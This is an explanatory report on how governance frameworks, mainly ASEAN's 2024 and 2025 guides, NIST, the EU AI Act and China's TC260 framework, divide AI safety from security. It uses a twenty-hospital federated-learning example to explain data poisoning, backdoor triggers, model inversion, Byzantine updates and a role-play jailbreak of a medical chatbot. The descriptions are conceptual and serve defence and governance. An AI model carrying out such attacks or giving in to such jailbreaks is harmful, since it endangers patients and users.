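# AI safety and AI security in governance frameworks: data poisoning, model inversion, dataset tampering and Byzantine attacks in federated learning

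## What safety and security mean in the ASEAN guide, and the four attacks it names

AI safety means protecting people from harm that an AI system causes. AI security means protecting the system, including its data and model, from deliberate interference or theft. Governments and international bodies have included both in guidance for organisations that build or use AI, though some also use "safety" to cover misuse and attack. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, defines the two separately in its February 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

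One of the ASEAN guide's seven principles is "Security and Safety". The guide defines safety as the safety of developers (who design or produce AI systems), deployers (who put them to use) and users. It defines security as the cybersecurity of AI systems, including defences against attacks specific to AI. It names data poisoning, model inversion, dataset tampering and Byzantine attacks in federated learning. It also includes other attacks that recover personal data from a model.

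The guide is voluntary and does not change national law. ASEAN recommends it mainly to companies and other organisations. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mainly recommend, filter or predict; a separate 2025 guide covers systems that generate text and images. Fong (2024) reports in *From Paper to Practice* that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024. Fong thinks a voluntary approach suits a region with no central legislature and very uneven regulatory capacity, but warns that the same flexibility could leave the guide without effect. Compliance also costs small firms more per head than large ones, and cybersecurity staff are scarce, which matters most for the guide's security recommendations.

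### What deployers are to do under each half

For safety, ASEAN says deployers should assess risks before a system is deployed, run relevant tests or obtain certification, and tell users about the risks, limits and safeguards. A person must be able to step in before an unsafe decision does harm, or the system must be able to disengage safely. ASEAN gives the example of a self-driving car whose driver can easily take back control.

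How much human control a system needs depends on the probability and severity of harm. The system may only advise a person who makes every decision, act under the supervision of a person who can intervene, or act alone. ASEAN notes that a tool for diagnosing patients will probably have a lower threshold for severity than one that recommends products to online shoppers.

Most of the guide's security advice would apply to any software. Deployers should work with developers on authentication and encryption, keep software up to date, control who has access, and write incident response plans. They should also draw up a minimum list of security tests, such as penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. The guide also lists business continuity, disaster recovery, connected devices and attacks through flaws that nobody has yet patched as considerations.

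These measures work better against some of the four attacks than others. Encryption and access control protect a stored dataset against tampering, but they do much less against someone who supplies bad data through a channel open to the public or queries a model from an ordinary paid account. A member of a federated project who logs in properly but sends a false contribution will pass every authentication check.

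ASEAN comes closer to the problem elsewhere in the guide, where it advises recording where data came from and how it changed, and warns that bad actors may skew a system if they know it learns from their inputs. But the risk assessment template in the annex, the part a busy deployer is most likely to use, has no question that names any of the four attacks, so a deployer could complete it honestly without considering model inversion.

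### Who counts as a user

ASEAN defines a user as any person or organisation that both interacts with an AI system or an "AI-enabled service" and can be affected by the system's decisions. A job applicant whose CV a recruiter runs through a screening tool is affected, but may never have interacted with the tool. Stretching the definition to call the recruitment process an "AI-enabled service" would include the applicant, but no similar stretch would include a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Read on its own, the definition of safety leaves out some of the people with the most to lose.

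The rest of the guide mostly corrects this by covering bystanders too. Its example of an unsafe decision is a vehicle that injures pedestrians, and the same paragraph gives "utmost priority" to the safety of the public as well as of users. The discussion of severity includes effects on people's lives and livelihoods, with special consideration for vulnerable and marginalised groups. The passage on biased data mentions harm to individuals affected by a decision, and the passage on feedback suggests a way for people to request a review of decisions that materially affected them.

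The template has the same gap. Question 3.1 covers only the probability and severity of harm to users, developers and deployers. A prompt beside it suggests considering whether to list all stakeholders and the impact on them, but an assessor can answer "no". Question 5.1 covers everyone the system affects, but it is in the part on communication, so the answer influences who receives which message and need not change the risk rating. The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024), ASEAN's own summary for businesses, repeats the narrow definition and leaves out both the pedestrian and the public. An organisation that adopts the template can close the gap by adding "and anyone else the system's decisions affect" to question 3.1.

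### The four attacks

ASEAN explains only Byzantine attacks, in a footnote, and leaves the other three terms undefined.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, an email provider's spam filter might learn from the messages that customers mark as "not spam". A spammer could open several hundred accounts, send advertisements to them and mark the advertisements as "not spam". After the next round of training, the filter would let them through to everyone.

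Dataset tampering is the unauthorised alteration of a stored, transmitted or referenced dataset, whatever the purpose. Suppose a café trains a small program on its sales records to decide how much milk to order, and a dismissed employee whose password still works changes the figures. If the program then learns from those figures, the tampering has also poisoned it. The two attacks don't always occur together. The spammer was allowed to click the button, so that poisoning involved no tampering. An employee who deletes sales records to hide a theft has tampered with the data but isn't trying to affect the program.

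In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs or its internal numbers to reconstruct features of the data it was trained on. Suppose a door camera recognises employees and reports how confident it is in each match. An intruder submits a blurred image, alters it slightly many times, and keeps each alteration that raises the score for one employee. The resulting picture may resemble her.

A Byzantine attack requires a group of participants training a model together, as in federated learning. For example, thousands of phones might jointly improve a keyboard's word suggestions, each sending updates based on its owner's typing. An attacker who hijacked a few of the phones could send false updates that make the keyboard suggest a particular brand. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem in computing, in which generals, some of them traitors, have to agree on a plan by messenger.

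ASEAN's footnote restricts the term "Byzantine" to participants (devices or servers) that behave erratically or send misleading contributions with the intent to corrupt the result. Engineers usually apply it more broadly, to any participant that may send anything, through fault or malice, possibly in coordination with others. The broad sense is more practical because the computer that collects the contributions cannot observe intent, and a broken device can send exactly the same numbers as a hostile one. Xie (2024) distinguishes Byzantine attacks from poisoning, which tampers with the data itself, for example by flipping the labels in a dataset. A Byzantine attacker tampers with what participants send after they have trained.

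The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses different names from the ASEAN guide for some of these attacks, so a deployer who has to answer to both documents has to match up their terms. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Its glossary has no entry for model inversion or Byzantine attacks. The nearest entries are "data reconstruction", for attacks that rebuild sensitive training data from aggregate information, and "model poisoning", for attacks that work through control of the model's parameters.

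### A running example: twenty hospitals

Suppose twenty hospitals want a model that flags scans for urgent review. No hospital may share its scans with the others, so they train the model jointly while each keeps its own data. The model scores each new scan from 0 to 1, and scans with high scores move to the top of the radiologist's list. The system is "traditional" AI in ASEAN's sense because its output is a prediction.

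A software company writes the code and runs the central server, so it is the developer. The hospitals are the deployers, and the radiologists are users. Patients never touch the system and, under a strict reading of the guide, may not be users, but a patient with a brain bleed has to wait if the model ranks her scan too low.

The training data are old scans that radiologists labeled "urgent" or "not urgent" at the time. Together the hospitals hold 100,000 of them. Four large hospitals have 10,000 each, and sixteen smaller ones have 3,750 each.

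The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Even a modest network used to read handwritten digits in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) had 1,663,370 of them. For each scan, the loss measures how far the model's score is from the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss is low.

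The gradient shows which way to adjust them. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla \ell(w)$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A wrong label produces a gradient that points the wrong way, and this is how poisoned data alter the parameters.

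### One round of federated learning

McMahan and colleagues at Google named federated learning and proposed its standard procedure, federated averaging. They designed it for very large numbers of phones that are often offline, so the server picks a random fraction of the devices for each round. Twenty hospitals with reliable connections can instead all take part in every round.

1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to every hospital.
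2. Each hospital splits its scans into small batches and takes one training step per batch. It may go through its scans several times. With batches of 50 and two passes, a small hospital takes 150 steps and a large one 400.
3. Hospital $k$ now has its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It sends the server its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. The scans stay where they are.
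4. The server averages the updates, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the scans, and adds the result to the old parameters.
5. The new parameters, $w_{t+1}$, are the starting point of the next round.

Step 4 is the formula that most attacks on federated learning exploit:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ the number of scans at hospital $k$, and $n$ the total number of scans. McMahan and colleagues write the update as a weighted average of the hospitals' parameters, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^{k}$, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. In the example, each large hospital has a weight of 10 per cent and each small one 3.75 per cent. If one parameter starts at 0.500, and the four large hospitals move it to 0.520 and the sixteen small ones to 0.510, its new value is 0.4 × 0.520 + 0.6 ×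 0.510 = 0.514.

Averaging the parameters of several models does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognize digits, using 600 images for each. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. The server therefore starts every round by sending all participants the same $w_t$. Because each participant can take many steps between rounds, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one in which participants send a gradient after every step.

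The server never sees the scans, so it cannot check a hospital's update or the $n_k$ it reports, and the formula does not limit how large an update may be. McMahan and colleagues listed the possibility that participants might send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a real system, but put it outside the scope of their paper. They also noted that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and usually holds far less, but that with a simple model that counts words, a single update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

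Security engineers sort attacks by the property they break. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot get sensitive information. Integrity means that data stay as their owners left them and that the model serves its intended purpose. Vassilev and colleagues regard integrity as violated when an attacker forces the system to produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective. Availability means that people can get the system's outputs promptly and rely on them. Poisoning can break integrity or availability. If it makes the hospitals' model flag every scan as urgent, the model is useless for sorting and availability is lost. If the model works well except on scans with a certain mark in the corner, which it always ranks as routine, integrity is lost but availability is intact. Planted behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, is called a backdoor.

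| Attack | What it could look like in the hospital case | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An outside clinic sends one hospital urgent scans with the label "not urgent", and the hospital trains on them | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Dataset tampering | An intruder with a stolen password changes labels in a hospital's archive | Integrity |
| Model inversion | Someone with access to the finished model reconstructs features of the scans behind it | Confidentiality |
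| Byzantine attack | One hospital's computer sends invented updates in step 3 | Integrity or availability |

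## Deciding whether a risk is one of safety, security or both

The ASEAN guide lists data poisoning under security, but if a poisoned model ranks a patient's scan too low, the result is a safety failure. Organisations classify such cases by whether someone intended the failure, what needs protection, or what kind of harm results, and these criteria sometimes lead to different classifications. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) wrote about power grids and similar infrastructure, where many kinds of engineer have to work together. They argued that defining "safety" and "security" early in a design saves time and leaves fewer risks uncovered.

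### The intent test: accident or adversary

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They say a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

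A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation and checks that the two numbers match. The checksum does not reveal deliberate changes by Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect those changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which Alice computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

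The hospitals' system could use both a checksum and a message authentication code. In each round, a small hospital reports that it trained on 3,750 scans. A toy checksum adds the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum, so 3 + 7 + 5 + 0 = 15 gives 5. If noise turns the number into 3,950, the digits add up to 17, and the server detects the error because 7 doesn't match the checksum of 5. An intruder on the line who wants to give the hospital more weight sends 9,750 with the checksum 1, and the server accepts it. A message authentication code would stop the intruder, but it would not stop the hospital itself from lying about its number of scans, because the hospital holds the key.

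Intent is therefore a good guide to choosing a defence. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, applies the same idea to written requirements. A rule against deleting files can have the same wording whether it is meant to protect against a bug or an intruder, so whether it is a safety or security requirement depends on which of them the writer is worried about.

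The test is hard to apply at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows who entered a wrong label or why. Some cases stay unclear even when the person is known. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point to casual users who feed hostile inputs to a system out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

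### The protected-party test: people or the system

Another test is who or what needs protection. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, which includes people, nature and property, and security as preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often hostile ones, from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, makes the same distinction, as do Qi and colleagues. The ASEAN guide comes close, defining safety in terms of people and security in terms of systems.

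This test helps an organisation choose a method of assessment. Security engineers use threat modelling, which starts from what an attacker could do to the system, while safety engineers use hazard analysis, which starts from the harm the system could do. Khlaaf argues that threat modelling is a poor way to find harms from a system that works as its builders intended. Her example is a self-driving car that is required to move into the right lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply meets the first requirement and breaks the second, with no attacker involved.

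The line between people and system is less clear for personal data. A patient's old scan is part of the system because it is in the training data, but exposing it harms the patient. Khlaaf accepts that safety and security overlap on privacy. A security failure can also lead to a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an adversary compromises the system, which then behaves abnormally and harms its users.

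### The kind-of-harm test

Some companies classify risks by the type of harm. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) gives harmful content, bias and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) as examples of safety problems. It puts adversarial threats and misuse under security, including data theft, data poisoning and impersonation. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 categories of harmful content in its safety taxonomy and 19 attacker objectives in its security taxonomy.

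Lists like these are easy to use because a moderator can classify a racist answer without asking who caused it. But the examples suit chatbots better than the hospitals' model, whose typical error is a bad ranking, and the lists don't cover harms that their writers did not think of.

Chang and colleagues themselves argue against treating the two lists separately, because attackers combine content manipulation with technical exploits. In their example, an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input to get past its content filter while also extracting confidential training data. The example is plausible, but Cisco sells security products. In its table comparing existing frameworks, only Cisco's own has a "Yes" in every row.

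People disagree more about the meaning of safety than of security. In February 2025, the month the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed security means protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. Some of them thought safety meant only that a model works reliably, while others included ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Under the narrower definition, bias may count as neither a safety risk nor a security risk.

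### Documents in which "safety" includes attacks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code.

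Under these definitions, a criminal who gets malicious code from a chatbot has exposed a safety problem, even if he didn't break into anything. A thief who copies the source code has exposed a security problem. Someone who poisons the hospitals' model has exposed both, because the interference causes a malfunction that harms patients. This overlap matters little in a survey of everything that could go wrong, but it makes the definitions a poor basis for dividing work between two teams.

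Lin and colleagues criticised the 2025 edition for a similarly broad use of "safety", which they think makes it harder to match techniques to risks. Qi and colleagues worry about how readers will understand the word. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, officials who distinguish safety from security may write rules that cover only accidents. Translation adds to the problem because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*, respectively).

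Qi and colleagues want any programme for managing AI risk to state explicitly that it covers both accidental harm and attacks, and to use knowledge from both safety and security. They would keep the two fields distinct, because they insist that each needs its own assumptions about what can go wrong. They do not ask everyone to adopt one definition, so a deployer comparing two frameworks should check how each defines "safety" before concluding that one of them has left out attacks.

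### The case for separation

Unlike accidents, attackers adapt to defences. Suppose a rare scanner fault leaves a mark in the corner of one scan in a million, and the mark makes the hospitals' model rank the scan as routine. If the hospitals take 100,000 scans a year, they can expect this to happen once in ten years and might reasonably accept the risk. But an attacker who learns about the mark can add it to any scan they can reach and cause the failure whenever they want. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time an attacker tries to cause it.

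The two problems also differ mathematically. Reducing accidents usually means making the average loss small over the inputs that the system will meet in ordinary use. Defending against an attacker means making the loss small even after the attacker has chosen the most damaging change available:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(w; x)\big] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \ell\big(w; a(x)\big)\Big]$$

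The parameters $w$ and the loss $\ell$ are as before, $x$ is a scan with its correct label, and $D$ is the everyday mix of scans. $A$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $a(x)$ is the scan after change $a$. The formula on the left requires a representative sample of scans, while the one on the right requires a list of what the attacker can do, which even a good sample does not provide.

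The evidence needed differs for the same reason. A low error rate on a representative sample supports a claim of safety, but a single successful attack can disprove a claim that a defence withstands attack. Qi and colleagues warn that applying this stricter standard everywhere may lead people to discard cheap measures that prevent many accidents, even though a determined attacker can bypass them.

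Safety and security also require different expertise and different rules about disclosure. In aviation, safety staff check maintenance and flying procedures, while security staff screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear weapons risks, it often found safety techniques easier to share, because information about security could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, a hospital can publish its model's error rate for each group of patients, but it would be unwise to publish the details of an attack that still works.

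Companies may overlook cybersecurity when a safety process does not mention attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but according to Qi and colleagues it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added legal requirements in 2022. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) now recommends specific cybersecurity documentation when a maker seeks permission to sell a device with cybersecurity risk.

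### The case against separation, and the replies

An event can involve both safety and security, so a rule that allows only one label will leave out one of them. An organisation can instead ask separately whether the event involves safety and whether it involves security, and record both answers. Khlaaf similarly treats a threat as one kind of hazard, which lets a safety assessment include attackers among the causes of harm. This approach is called security-informed safety. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists several other methods for analysing safety and security together.

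Intent is often unknown at first. If an organisation has to name the cause before anyone can act, staff tend to choose the more comfortable explanation, which is usually an accident. Allowing "unknown" as an answer removes that pressure. The organisation should then act as if there might be an attacker until the evidence suggests otherwise. This wastes time and money when the cause turns out to be a typing error.

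A gap between two teams is harder to deal with. At one of the twenty hospitals, a safety team might test the model's accuracy and assume that the labels are genuine. A security team might protect the archive against intruders and assume that authorised suppliers send correct data. Even though each team had done its job, both would miss wrong labels from an outside clinic.

Shared vocabulary can hide a gap between safety and security work. Khlaaf explains that "red teaming" in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A manager who reads "red teaming completed" in one team's report may think it covers the other team's work too.

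Qi and colleagues give some evidence that documents about safety cover security less. In one language model's technical report, they found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", all in a general context. Word counts are a crude measure, since a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety, but Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom discuss adversarial weaknesses systematically.

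The usual approach is to manage safety and security work under one system but keep their tests and evidence separate. In its guidance, for example, the FDA asks for documentation specific to cybersecurity. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment staff, the FDA also treats cybersecurity as part of device safety and tells manufacturers to build it into their quality management.

Safety and security also need common management because improving one can damage the other. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, can make the model harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. For the hospitals, that could mean ranking more real patients wrongly to stop an attack that may never come. Safety features can also help attackers. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections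 as examples. Two teams with separate targets have no good way to settle such conflicts, so someone needs authority over both.

Tallam (2025) argues in *Security-First AI* that security has to come first, because an attacker can undo any safety measure built on an insecure system. Qi and colleagues agree that security is often a precondition for safety. But security isn't sufficient, since a perfectly protected model can still be wrong about patients. Lin and colleagues conclude that strength in either safety or security cannot make up for weakness in the other.

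Accepting the intent test also does not require dividing the work by intent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but groups its chapters by shared defences. It puts safety with robustness, which includes resistance to adversaries, and puts security with privacy.

### A record that separates cause from consequence

An organisation can keep what is useful in all three tests by recording cause and consequence separately. The intent test supplies the question about cause, and the other two help to describe the consequences. The procedure has six steps:

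1. Write one plain sentence about what went wrong or could go wrong.
2. Record the cause. Did anyone deliberately interfere with the system, its data or its model, or take something from them? Answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and note the evidence.
3. Record the effect on the system. Did it lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, or none of these?
4. Record the effect on people. Name everyone who could be hurt, including those who never use the system, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm is.
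5. Choose the label. Write "safety" if step 4 names anyone, and "security" if the answer in step 2 is "yes" or "unknown". Many records will have both labels. A record with neither is an ordinary fault.
6. Name one person who is responsible for the record, even if two teams share the work, and set a date for reviewing any "unknown".

The only question in Step 2 is whether the interference was deliberate. For a user who tests a chatbot's limits out of curiosity, the answer is "yes", whether or not the user meant harm.

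Before a harm occurs, its cause is unknown, so the risk needs two records, one for an accident and one for an attack. For example, a software fault or an intruder can cause wrong labels. The effect on patients may be similar in both records, but the likelihood and the defences will differ.

Treating every "unknown" cause as a possible attack would take too much work if the hospitals had to fully investigate each wrong label. They could instead correct and count isolated errors, and mark the cause as "unknown" only when errors cluster around one account, supplier or type of scan.

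### The procedure on five cases

| Case | Deliberate interference or theft? | Effect on the system | People who could be hurt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault mislabels scans | No | Wrong labels, though nobody attacked their integrity | Patients whose scans the model ranks too low | Safety |
| Someone relabels scans on purpose | Yes | Loss of integrity | Patients whose scans the model ranks too low | Both |
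| Someone reconstructs a patient's record from the model | Yes | Loss of confidentiality | The patient | Both |
| A model is biased, and nobody attacked it | No | None | Patients in the group it serves badly | Safety |
| A user talks a chatbot past its rules | Yes | Loss of the safeguard's integrity | Anyone who acts on the answer or is its target | Both, or security alone if the answer can hurt nobody |

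The two cases of wrong labels may look identical when a hospital discovers them. Suppose one of the large hospitals has 2,000 urgent scans among its 10,000, and 400 of the urgent ones show small bleeds. If a software fault changes 200 urgent labels at random to "not urgent", it will mislabel 40 scans with small bleeds on average, a tenth of the total. An attacker who wants the model to miss small bleeds can change the labels on 200 of those scans, half of the total.

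In both cases, 2 per cent of the hospital's labels are wrong. An auditor who measures only the overall error rate in a random sample would get about the same result in each case, and might decide that the rate is tolerable. The hospital should therefore treat the cause as unknown at first and check how the errors are distributed. It should also copy the archive and the access logs before correcting anything, because the corrections could destroy evidence of who changed the labels.

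Lin and colleagues and the ASEAN guide both list model inversion as a security matter, a label that omits the harm to the patient whose record is reconstructed. A security team can restrict access to the model, but the patient may still suffer if an employer or insurer learns about her illness. ASEAN's narrow definition of safety may not cover her, but the entry for people requires someone to consider her.

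This kind of exposure can happen without an attacker. A model that generates text might repeat part of a patient's record to a user who was not trying to get it. That accident belongs under safety, because the answer in step 2 is "no". But anyone who hears about it could try to extract more, so the hospital should open a separate risk record for a deliberate attack.

The biased model would pass a security audit. Perhaps the archive contains few scans of children, and the model often ranks their urgent scans too low. No one has tampered with the hospitals' data, and no password has leaked. Lin and colleagues mention a similar case, a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. The Security-First approach does not help these children, who need more representative data or a separate test of the model's accuracy for their age group.

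Someone can still be responsible for a risk when the answer in step 2 is "No". According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the first *International AI Safety Report* placed bias among malfunctions that can lead to "unintended harm". Such harm can still be easy to foresee. A hospital that knows it has few scans of children can expect more errors on those scans, and should record that it knew.

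Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that must not recommend doses of medicine. A user asks it to play a pharmacist in a story, and it recommends a dose. People often call this jailbreaking. Lin and colleagues classify deliberate jailbreaking as a security problem, while Bengio and colleagues count harm from malicious misuse under safety. The record can include both views. If the user had simply asked for a dose and received a recommendation, the label would be safety alone, because nobody would have interfered with the chatbot.

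Qi and colleagues argue that a jailbreak matters even when the answer it produces is useless, because the safeguard that failed is a critical part of the system. They add that the same weakness may do more damage in a more capable model. They are replying to critics of jailbreaking research, who say that the answers it produces, such as instructions for a bomb, are too naive and impractical to be dangerous. The critics may be right about the entry for people, but the hospital still has to fix the failure recorded in the entry for the system.

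## Finding where laws and official guidance place each attack

Once an organisation has recorded a risk, it needs to know what official documents require or recommend. Many of these documents are voluntary. Governments put the four attacks under different headings and sometimes use different names for them, so a deployer who searches only for ASEAN's terms, or only in chapters on security, will miss some of the relevant guidance.

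### Three questions to ask of any document

The first step is to find out where the document places safety and security. Its scope and definitions are more reliable evidence than its title or chapter headings, because governments sometimes put "safety" in the title of a text that also covers attacks. If the text covers only safety or only security, the organisation will need another document for the other.

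The next question is which attacks it covers. Search the full text, since a glossary or index can leave out terms that appear in the body. It helps to look for other common names as well:

- For data poisoning, try "backdoor", "Trojan", "label flipping" and "manipulated training data".
- For dataset tampering, try "integrity", "provenance" and "unauthorised modification".
- For model inversion, try "reconstruction", "inference attack", "confidentiality attack" and "reverse engineer".
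- For Byzantine attacks, try "federated", "model poisoning", "malicious updates" and "compromised clients".

A law or guidance document can name an attack without requiring anyone to deal with it. The verb in the sentence that names the attack shows whether the document requires a response, recommends one or only mentions the attack.

The last step is to check whether the document is legally binding. A law normally states who must comply, from what date, and what the penalty is. Voluntary guidance has no penalty, but a company that promises in a contract to follow it is bound by the contract. The twenty hospitals could require this in a contract with the software company that runs their server.

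### ASEAN's guide on generative AI

The introduction to ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI keeps "Security and Safety" as a single principle, as it was in 2024, although the chapter titles seem to separate the two. Chapter 3.6 is called "Security" and chapter 3.8 "Safety and Alignment Research & Development", but chapter 3.8 deals only with research. It proposes that member states share their findings and connect their national AI safety institutes. The guide's practical advice on making a system safe is mostly in chapter 3.3, on development and deployment, and chapter 3.5, on outside testing.

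ASEAN also defines security slightly differently in 2025, as maintaining a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, "including against malicious attacks". The word "including" means the definition could also cover accidents. For example, a power cut that takes a chatbot offline is a loss of availability, so it could count as a security matter, although it would fail the intent test.

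The principle names only one of the four attacks, data poisoning. It also names prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. For other attacks, ASEAN refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which NIST has since replaced. The list of risks describes model inversion without naming it, warning that malicious actors may reconstruct sensitive information through their prompts. ASEAN puts that risk under privacy and confidentiality, whereas the 2024 guide put the same kind of attack under security.

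The new guide's chapter on security mentions neither Byzantine attacks nor federated learning. The 2024 list still applies, though, because ASEAN says the earlier definitions and recommendations hold unless the new guide specifies otherwise. Unlike the 2024 guide, the 2025 policy recommendations are for officials working at the regional level. They are headed "Areas for ASEAN to explore", so they contain little for a company to comply with.

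### NIST's risk management framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate items. It defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition covers harm to the pedestrian and the patient, which ASEAN's narrow definition of safety leaves out.

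NIST mentions data poisoning under "secure and resilient", along with inputs altered to fool a model and the theft of models or training data. Resilience means being able to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, so this heading also covers some accidents.

Model inversion is harder to place because it could count as a security or a privacy problem. In its framework, NIST treats stealing training data as a security concern, but it also warns, under the separate characteristic "privacy-enhanced", that AI systems may let people infer private information about individuals. A hospital with separate security and privacy teams should make sure that one of them is responsible for model inversion.

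In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These removals would not change where the framework places safety and security, but an organisation that cites the framework should still give the version number so readers know which text it means.

### The EU AI Act and the code for general-purpose models

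The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions. The provider, usually the developer, must make sure that the system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

Article 15's paragraphs on accuracy and robustness cover much of what ASEAN means by "safety", although the word isn't in the article's heading. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from its interactions with people. Article 9 separately requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so someone looking for the Act's safety duties has to read both articles.

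The Act's paragraph on cybersecurity requires providers to have measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name model inversion, but model inversion is a confidentiality attack. Deliberate tampering with a training dataset comes under data poisoning, which the Act describes as an attempt to manipulate that dataset.

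A Byzantine attack fits the Act's categories less well. The Act uses "model poisoning" for the manipulation of pre-trained components, meaning ready-made parts that a developer trains further, which doesn't quite describe a hospital sending false updates during training. The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and the hospital is an authorised participant. A regulator could still treat false updates as a weakness that the provider should have dealt with, especially because the word "include" suggests that the Act's list isn't exhaustive. But in a federated system, a measure against model poisoning in the Act's sense may not protect the server from its own participants.

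Article 15 does not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU product safety law. A provider that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

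The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help providers of these models comply. Its "Safety and Security" chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers have applied since 2 August 2025.

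Providers that sign commit separately to keeping the risks from the model's behaviour at an acceptable level (safety) and to protecting the model against theft and unauthorised access (security). One framework and one report cover both commitments. The chapter would not apply to the hospitals' model, which only ranks scans.

### China's framework and the problem of translation

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework for governing AI risks in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The official English title, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, translates it as "safety".

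The 2024 version separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise from its use. It lists poisoned training data among the inherent risks, alongside biased algorithms and unreliable outputs. The English version therefore places data poisoning under "inherent safety risks", whereas ASEAN puts it under security. The translators had to choose one English word, and "security" would have fitted poisoning better but bias worse, so the choice of "safety" doesn't show that Chinese officials see poisoning as an accident.

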